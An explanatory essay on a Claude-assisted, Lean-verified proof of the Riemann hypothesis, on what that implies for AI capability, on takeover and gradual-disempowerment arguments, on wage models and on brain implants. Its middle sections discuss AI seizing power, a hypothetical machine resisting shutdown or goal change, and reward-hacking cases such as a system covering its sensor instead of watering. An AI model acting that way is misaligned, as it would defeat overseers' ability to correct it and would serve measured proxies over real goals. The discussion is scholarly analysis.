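Somebody already knew the answer to every FrontierMath problem, but nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which can be divided evenly only by 1 and themselves. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to estimate how many primes lie below a given number. For one million, his method gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The hypothesis implies that the estimate's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for one million.

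Bernhard Riemann reached the idea in 1859 through a formula now called the zeta function. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns zero, are complex numbers, which have two parts and can be plotted as points on a plane. Riemann showed that the positions of these zeros determine how far the primes stray from the estimate. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie on the vertical line where the first part is one-half. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer in 2021 that trillions of zeros lie on the line. Because there are infinitely many zeros, such checks cannot prove the hypothesis.

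In August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known result about the fraction of zeros on the critical line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that a proof was no closer than a week earlier. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the problem. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called this the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that humans and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

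On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof. He had worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to mid-November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). He released about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

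### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge chose the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's technique came from calculus and does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says that his contribution was to replace this technique with a chain of transformations, while Claude calculated how long the chain had to be. MeteoWeb instead credits Claude with suggesting the chain. Alpöge's account is the better evidence, but even he may not be able to divide the credit exactly. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

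He did say that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a newspaper report that appears in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The comparison fits the facts, since Claude failed in August and succeeded after an expert chose the approach. But Anthropic has not said whether both attempts used the same version of Claude, so a better model might explain the difference as much as the expert's guidance does.

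OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, also built on human work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that it followed a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. Neither case therefore shows an AI system choosing a great problem, finding a new approach and completing the proof without help. The results are no less impressive for this, because human mathematicians build on each other's work in the same way.

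A human working without AI may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis at about the same time. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof he had worked on for almost 12 years. It takes a completely different approach, and mathematicians are still working through its 900 pages, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Brian Conrad of Stanford University found it credible and without major gaps, though he supervised Masullo's doctorate and so is not a neutral judge. If the draft holds up, humans could solve the problem without AI, and the clearest advantage of working with AI was that it took six weeks instead of almost 12 years.

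### What the computer check establishes

When Lean checks a proof, a small program called the *kernel* accepts each step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. It does not matter who wrote the proof or how many wrong turns they took. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

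On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes it at length. The signatories ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. They also worked from an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

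Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own checks, confirming that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This rules out the simplest way to cheat, which would be to hide an unproved assumption among the 17 million lines.

People have to check whether the theorem at the top of a file is the famous problem or an easier one with the same name, because a kernel cannot check this. In this case they could compare it with a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's version. He also proved a more general form that covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not every function to which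 mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

The Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly true. The news came from an Anthropic employee in the week the company floated on the stock market, but that hardly matters because outsiders can run the same checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

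### A proof that nobody fully understands

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, has said that no human yet fully understands the proof. Tao said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Several news reports say a written version would run to 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said this number was a joke. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians could get it below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

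Datta reported that one team had compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note that explains part of the argument. She takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). If the sum always stays below a certain limit, the hypothesis must be true, because even one zero off the line would push the sum above that limit. Holtz does not prove that the sum stays below it. That is the hardest step, and for now the Lean code is its only complete proof. According to MeteoWeb, she wrote the note with help from ChatGPT.

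Mathematicians' difficulty in reading the Riemann proof may be temporary. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis took up 49 pages, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. But Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the quasi-Riemann proof consisted largely of familiar ideas that nobody had put together, while the Riemann proof seemed completely different at first glance.

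Some mathematicians doubt that a proof without understanding is a mathematical achievement. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. She may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but getting the result still counts in a comparison of abilities. A company or an army that only needs the result will not care whether anyone enjoyed working it out.

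The case also bears on whether people could supervise a mind whose reasoning they cannot follow. Here they could, at least in one respect. They knew within a day that Claude's work was correct, because the question was stated exactly and a small, trusted program could check the answer. No such program exists for tax policy. If an AI system recommended a new law and gave reasons that no human could follow, people would have to trust it or wait to see how the law turned out.

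### Work without an answer key

AI does less well when success depends on judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors assessed the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way.

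Two papers are a small sample, people who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the pattern is informative. The agents could handle the code, which either runs or crashes, but fell short at deciding what was worth finding out. In mathematics, Lean can reject thousands of bad proofs with little computation, so a mathematician needs only one good attempt among them. No program can pick out one good research paper from a thousand poor ones in the same way.

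Anthropic's figures on its own research show a similar gap between how much of the work AI does and how much it speeds up the research. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. It found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research, which fits Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half the work.

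### Has superintelligence arrived?

On 22 November Elon Musk said on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses humans and speeds up technological change. He was replying to a joke by Liv Boeree about the Riemann hypothesis and the value of AI companies. His post named no model and gave no evidence, El Cronista (2026) reported, though he had praised the proof as the work of a superintelligence the day before. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who has long doubted that language models will reach human-level intelligence, replied within hours that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions (level 5 self-driving), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots cannot match what an eight-year-old does without any training.

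Some of LeCun's examples are stronger than others. Robots' manual skill hardly matters here, because the definition of superintelligence covers only cognitive performance. Driving is a better example, because engineers solved the mechanical part long ago and the rest is mostly seeing, predicting and deciding. The 20 hours a 17-year-old takes to learn to drive are less relevant, because they measure how fast someone learns rather than how well they eventually perform, and the 17-year-old has already spent 17 years learning how objects and people move.

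Musk's claim fails even without these examples. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, and the Riemann proof is evidence about only one. There is a strong case that Claude is superhuman at proving theorems, at least when an expert steers it. But "virtually all" allows a few exceptions like noughts and crosses, not driving or judging which research is worth doing. Present systems would also fail Good's older standard, a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, for the same reasons.

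People who worry about AI had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign before Alpöge's announcement. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. After the announcement, according to Understanding AI, Yudkowsky called it the mathematical result that people had named in advance as the canary for dangerously advanced AI. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss the result now because a machine achieved it. But treating it as a sign of danger relied on the assumption that a machine able to prove the hypothesis would be capable of nearly everything else. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this assumption is false, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

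Such systems could still be important and do harm. A machine that is superhuman only at mathematics and programming could speed up work on its successors. Employers also do not need a machine that is good at everything, because hardly any job requires that.

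## How humans could lose their place

A superintelligence could exist without sidelining people, but people could lose control to AI in several ways. AI systems might seize it, people might lose it gradually as employers and governments needed them less, or people might choose to hand it over because AI made better decisions.

### AI systems that seize power

The case for expecting AI to seize power starts from two claims in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. A machine far more intelligent than Einstein could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which is as useful to a drug cartel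 as to a hospital. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi can't do so once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would calculate fewer digits if it had a different one. More computers and electricity would help too, and people are using those. The machine could therefore come into conflict with humanity without hating it.

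Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would be useful. More money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back in the same way. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad finds no good argument for that.

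People who expect a catastrophe answer that training might not give an AI system such scruples. Developers can only reward what they can measure, and systems learn to exploit the gap between that and what the developers want. Thorstad describes a system that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening the chests they were for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gave everyone tumours to test drugs on them, because people had told it to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused for sensible moral reasons. He concludes that systems trained on most of what people have written are unlikely to misunderstand us so crudely.

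The refusal is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the instruction, but weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do, since an agent can understand why something is wrong and still do it. Still, Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power does not by itself show that AI systems will pursue it by any means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. He expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That case is the worrying one because a superintelligence is more likely than anything else to have such a chance.

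### Would a more rational machine be a better one?

Many people hope that a superintelligence would be too wise to mistreat us. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether reason alone can give anyone moral aims. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, which suggests that a machine could learn every fact and still want only sand. Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself tells us how to treat others. If he was right, very rational machines might arrive at the same moral aims whatever their makers built them for. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog called Hume's side reasonable, because it seems ridiculous to expect a machine designed to fight wars, one designed to win chess games and one designed to comfort lonely people to all want the same things.

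According to Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the hopeful view requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold would be one in eight. The third looks especially doubtful, since people often do what they believe is wrong.

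Bostrom argued that even all this might not be enough. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still plan the rest of his week brilliantly. Similarly, a machine might plan very well but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand morality.

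In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that humans will lose control assumes machines with general intelligence, while the claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal concerns only skill at finding means to an end. If so, the two claims don't combine into a valid argument. A machine with general intelligence could presumably question whether a goal such as counting sand was worth pursuing.

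The natural reply is that a machine deciding whether to change its goals would have to judge by its existing values, since it has no others. Häggström admits that this kind of reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that the machine's final goals are stable, and they would not be if moral truths could compel it to change them. But the objection also has a gap, because being able to question a goal does not imply giving it up. A general asked to win a war can reflect on whether the war is just and win it anyway.

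*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) instead rejects the separation of intelligence from values, because living things evolved to learn and reason about whatever helps them survive. This seems true of animals, but it offers little comfort, because an intelligent animal's values can still be bad for others, as a tiger's are for deer.

The orthogonality thesis is probably correct as a claim about what is possible, which is all Bostrom claimed for it. He added in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. We therefore can't infer from the thesis how likely a hostile superintelligence is. It only removes one reason for confidence, the idea that a machine intelligent enough to overpower us would necessarily be too good to do it.

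### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that societies serve human interests for two reasons: people make deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and institutions need human labour and thought to function. They think we overlook this need because we have never seen a society without it.

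The economy is the clearest example. American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the national economy, and for more than a century about 60% of national income has gone to labour. Farmers and shippers supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they earn wages. If AI did the work, people would lose those wages, and companies would sell to whoever still had money. Some of those customers might be AI systems buying chips and electricity on behalf of other companies.

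Culture has depended on people too, because beliefs, customs and songs need someone to pass them on. A good recipe spreads because it feeds people. Harmful ideas also spread, but a cult that starves its members eventually has no one left to pass on its beliefs. AI systems could write and repeat ideas that ruin human lives, and those ideas might spread despite the harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and people later found that a few lines of text could bring out the same personality in unrelated models. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so this is only a hint of how culture might work without humans.

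States need taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to shoot at a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered government with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore pay less attention to their citizens. Automating the police would also weaken a check on the government, because human officers may be reluctant to use force against protesters who include their relatives.

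Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but make a smaller share of economic and political decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get food or housing in a wealthy world, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, but it need not.

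History gives the theory only partial support. Plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved but did not serve their interests, so being needed helps people only if they can withhold their work. Governments also look after many pensioners who will never work again. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that today's pensioners live in countries that need the work of most other citizens, and that younger voters expect to grow old. There has never been a country where almost no one's work was needed, so we can't check what would happen to its people.

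*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. The criticism has some force. If millions of people lost their incomes, they might riot and disrupt chip production, or elect a government that closed the data centres. But they would have to act while they still had enough power to affect the outcome.

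### Ownership and votes

People could lose their place even if they owned the AI systems and elected the government, though a common objection is that these powers would protect them. Someone who lives on dividends doesn't need a job, and a whole country could in principle live that way, perhaps comfortably and for a long time. But ownership is a legal right, and people keep it only as long as governments and courts enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if AI did nearly all the work and the state supported everyone else, the state would have economic power over its citizens and they would have little over the state. Redistribution would then give people an income but make their political position worse.

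Voting also offers only partial protection, because politicians might rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and tell them what existing law says. Good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work, as Norway showed by remaining a democracy after it found oil. But Norway still needs its workers, so its example is weaker evidence that democracy would survive if AI replaced them.

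It also matters which people own the machines. If a thousand shareholders controlled every important AI system, humans would still decide what happened, but nearly all of humanity would be sidelined. Owners can also lose control without losing their property. A child who inherits a company may own every share while trustees make all the decisions until the child grows up. AI could leave its owners in much the same position, but permanently.

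### Handing over decisions

People might instead give AI authority deliberately, because it decides better than they do. Many governments did something similar when they gave independent central banks the power to set interest rates, because they expected experts to do it better than ministers who wanted to win the next election. Parliaments can usually take that power back by changing the law.

Whether a handover sidelines people depends largely on whether they can reverse it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a city council that lets AI run its traffic lights still controls its traffic if it can decide to put buses first, check whether they are getting faster, and change the system if they aren't. It loses control when it can no longer do these things,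 even if the lights work perfectly. People can also lose control without AI gaining any. If the council dismissed its traffic engineers and the software then failed, neither the council nor the AI would control the junctions.

Competition makes it harder to limit how much work is handed over to AI. If one trading firm has a person approve every deal and its rival lets AI trade in milliseconds, the first firm keeps more control but probably loses money. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on armies and government offices. Deliberate delegation can therefore turn into gradual disempowerment. Each handover might be sensible by itself, but after twenty years managers might find that nobody on the staff still knows how to do the work.

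Chin and colleagues also describe a distinction drawn by Adam Bales, a philosopher who writes about AI takeover. AI could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchisement could happen to people who were comfortable, well treated and had chosen it, and some writers think it would be good.

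### Gains from trade and the wage ceiling

A person without political power might still hope to earn a living. Economists who are relaxed about AI often cite *comparative advantage*, David Ricardo's nineteenth-century argument that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 adverts or check 20 contracts, while Maria can write 4 adverts or check 2 contracts. The AI is far better at both. But in the time it takes to check one contract, the AI could write five adverts, while Maria could write only two in the time she takes, so she has a comparative advantage in checking contracts. If the AI's owner gives her four adverts for each contract she checks, both gain. She gets eight adverts an hour instead of the four she could write herself, and the owner gives up four adverts per contract instead of five.

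The same example shows why this does not guarantee Maria a living. The AI can check a contract in the time it takes to write five adverts, so the owner would never pay Maria more per contract than that AI time costs. She checks two contracts an hour, which would take the AI six minutes. If the AI costs a dollar an hour to run, she can earn at most ten cents an hour.

If AI does a task for $2, no customer who cares only about the result will pay a person more than that. Someone who completes ten tasks a day can then earn at most $20, or $5 if the price falls to 50 cents. Working harder on each task doesn't raise this limit, and nothing in Ricardo's argument keeps it above the cost of food and rent. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but most were no longer worth the price of their hay.

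The ceiling on wages can also rise. If other customers needed the chips more and bid the price of the task up to $50, the same worker could earn up to $500 a day. A person's wage therefore depends on how scarce computing power is, as well as on what AI can do.

### A world where nobody would miss us

In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. His two main assumptions are that AI, given enough computing power, can eventually do every kind of economically valuable work, including physical work by controlling machines, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He also assumes competitive markets that pay workers and computers what they add to output.

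In the model, people and computers are interchangeable at a fixed rate for each kind of work:

work done = L + Q/α

Here *L* is the amount of human labour, *Q* is the computing power used, and *α* is the computing power needed to do what a person does in one unit of time. A high *α* means that computers can do the job but need a lot of computing power. Restrepo also distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or growing food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as arts and crafts, which need not.

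His first result is that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, so humans do not keep any of it to themselves through comparative advantage. If only people grew food, the food supply would stay roughly fixed while computers produced more and more of everything else, and food would hold back the whole economy. People might still do some bottleneck work alongside AI, and they might remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

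Wages then settle at or below the value of the computing power that would replace the worker, which generalizes the $2 ceiling. Since computing power keeps growing and human labour doesn't, workers' share of national income approaches zero, even if their wages don't fall. If a country's workers together earn $1 trillion a year while its income grows from $2 trillion to $1,000 trillion, their share falls from 50% to 0.1%.

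In Restrepo's model, however, total wages never fall below their level before AI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. An efficient economy would therefore employ them outside the zone only if their work were worth at least as much there. So a ceiling of $20 a day could not apply to everyone, because people would do better by trading among themselves.

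Restrepo says the argument only works if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land, energy and metals, and AI-run companies might outbid it for them. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could begin this way. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of these resources. He adds that even if it did not, combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources too. That is true of people as a group, but it would not help someone who rents and owns no land. The result also concerns total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gained.

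If computing power is scarce, wages adjust gradually as AI takes over one task after another. But if computing power is plentiful and better algorithms are still needed, workers may earn high wages until AI learns the last task they can do, and then their pay may suddenly fall.

Restrepo's figures also suggest that the end state might be a long way off. He estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have between 80,000 and eight million times the computers' total capacity. But AI may need far less computation than a brain for many jobs, just as a pocket calculator does for long division. In that case, the wage ceiling would apply sooner and be lower.

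Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, thinks some of the loss would not be financial. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in a world of advanced AI "we would not be missed". This would still be true if a society raised everyone's income by sharing out the profits from computing, as he suggests.

People might keep a larger place than the model allows if customers want things made by humans. Restrepo replies that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. Few parents would deny a sick child the best medical care because a machine provided it. This reply is convincing for medicine but less so for sport. People still watch human chess players, although computers beat all of them, because they want to see what a person can do. No amount of computing power can replace that sort of work, so the ceiling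 does not apply to it. But only so many people can make a living by playing chess, and their customers would need an income from somewhere. Even rich entertainers could have no more say than anyone else in how AI ran the economy.

### What employment figures show so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for early effects of AI on employment in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

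Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left the exposed group about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

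Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. AI may not be the cause, but interest rates now look like a weak explanation, because allowing for them only reduces the fall to 17.8 points. Critics of an earlier version of the work, including economists at Google, had blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026).

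Remote work is a more plausible alternative explanation. Many jobs exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and employers may be less willing to hire beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. This would explain why only the young are affected. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work, the gap only narrowed to 15.2 points. Education made a bigger difference. After they allowed for interest rates, remote work and the share of graduates in each occupation together, the gap was 8 points, and they could no longer rule out chance.

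This does not show that education, rather than AI, explains the decline. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may be good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The pattern of job losses does suggest that AI played a role, because young people's employment fell most in occupations where users of Anthropic's Claude mainly had it do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly used it as an aid. But employment trends in exposed and unexposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly describe their results as early indicators and make no claim about causes.

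AI is also spreading through the economy more slowly than news coverage might suggest. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the survey question unchanged, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use it in a little under five years. The share is only a rough guide to how much work AI does, because a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has automated its call centre.

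Using AI also does not necessarily produce much more of what customers want. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. As long as AI can't do those jobs, faster coding should make the people who can do them more valuable.

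## Experiments on linking people with computers

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Kevin Warwick have all argued that humans could keep up with superior AI by connecting themselves to it. Researchers have been putting implants into people for decades, so there is some evidence about what a direct link to a computer does for a person.

Linking a person with a computer could restore a lost function, so that a paralysed woman can type again. It could also add a channel, so that a healthy person can send or receive signals in a new way, or add intelligence, so that the person reasons, remembers or decides better. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) illustrate a similar distinction with a calculator, which helps us get a multiplication right without making us any better at mathematics. Restoring lost functions would only return people to where they were before AI overtook them. A new channel would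 help them keep up with AI only if slow communication is what holds them back.

### Warwick's implants

Warwick's *Cyborg 1.0*, an article in Wired magazine, describes how a doctor put a silicon chip into his arm in August 1998, when he was a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. The chip, similar to those vets were already putting into cats, exchanged radio signals with antennas around his department. This let a computer follow his movements, open his laboratory door as he approached, switch on the lights and play "Hello" at the main entrance. The chip was not connected to his nerves and would have worked just as well in his pocket.

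The 2002 implant linked directly to Warwick's nervous system through 100 electrodes that surgeons put into the median nerve of his left arm (Warwick, 2007). The electrodes could record the nerve's signals when he moved his hand and could stimulate the nerve. *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson et al., 2003) reports tests from 14 March to 18 June 2002. The researchers connected the implant to an artificial hand with sensors for force and slipping, and fed the sensors' readings back to Warwick as stimulation. While blindfolded, he used this feedback to grip an object with the right force. He also controlled the hand in Reading over the Internet from New York, and steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand.

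During the same trial, doctors placed electrodes in a nerve in the arm of Warwick's wife, Irena. When she closed her hand, he could feel a pulse, a signal closer to Morse code than to shared thoughts.

Warwick was both the only subject and the lead researcher, so the evidence is limited, but it shows that a healthy person can gain a new channel to a computer. His response to the stimulation improved considerably during the trial, which suggests that he learned to interpret it. The team found no infection or lasting harm, and removed the implant because the connection through his skin was wearing out. The tests did not measure whether he could think better, and he could have steered the wheelchair by pushing a joystick with the same hand.

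### Typing and speaking through an implant

In most later trials, surgeons put the electrodes into or onto the brain, usually in an area that controls movement. When a paralysed participant tries to move a finger or say a word, the muscles may not respond, but the neurons still fire. A program called a *decoder*, trained on that person's signals, works out what they were trying to do.

Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a trial in which two people attempted the finger movements of ordinary typing and a language model corrected the resulting text. Calibrating the system took as few as 30 sentences, and both participants used it at home. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the faster participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak.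 The slower one had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, and could not speak. The faster participant typed 110 characters a minute, compared with 90 for an earlier implant that decoded attempted handwriting.

Musk's company Neuralink has participants imagine moving ten fingers, each assigned to a letter, and reports typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026).

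Speech implants can be faster. In *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute reported on a woman with ALS who used an implant and a computer to turn her attempts to speak into text. A team at the University of California, Davis, gave another speech implant to a man called Casey. In Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he and a researcher describe how he used it at home almost every day for nearly two years, with no researcher in the room. Neuralink's best speech result comes from one participant's first week, according to a Russian news report, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026).

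| Trial | Participants | Words a minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, Mass General Brigham | 2 | 22 (the faster one) | 1.6% |
| Typing, Neuralink | several | up to 40 | no figure given |
| Speech, Stanford | 1 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Speech, Davis | 1 | about 32 | 2.5% |
| Speech, Neuralink | 1 | 75 | 5.8% |

The Stanford and Davis error rates come from the teams' journal papers of 2023 and 2024, and both are for a vocabulary of about 125,000 words. The trials differ too much to rank the devices. An error rate of 5.8% means about one wrong word in 17. People in ordinary conversation speak at roughly 150 words a minute, twice as fast as the quickest of these implants. The implants are an enormous gain for somebody who could not speak at all, but someone who can speak would communicate more slowly and make more errors with one.

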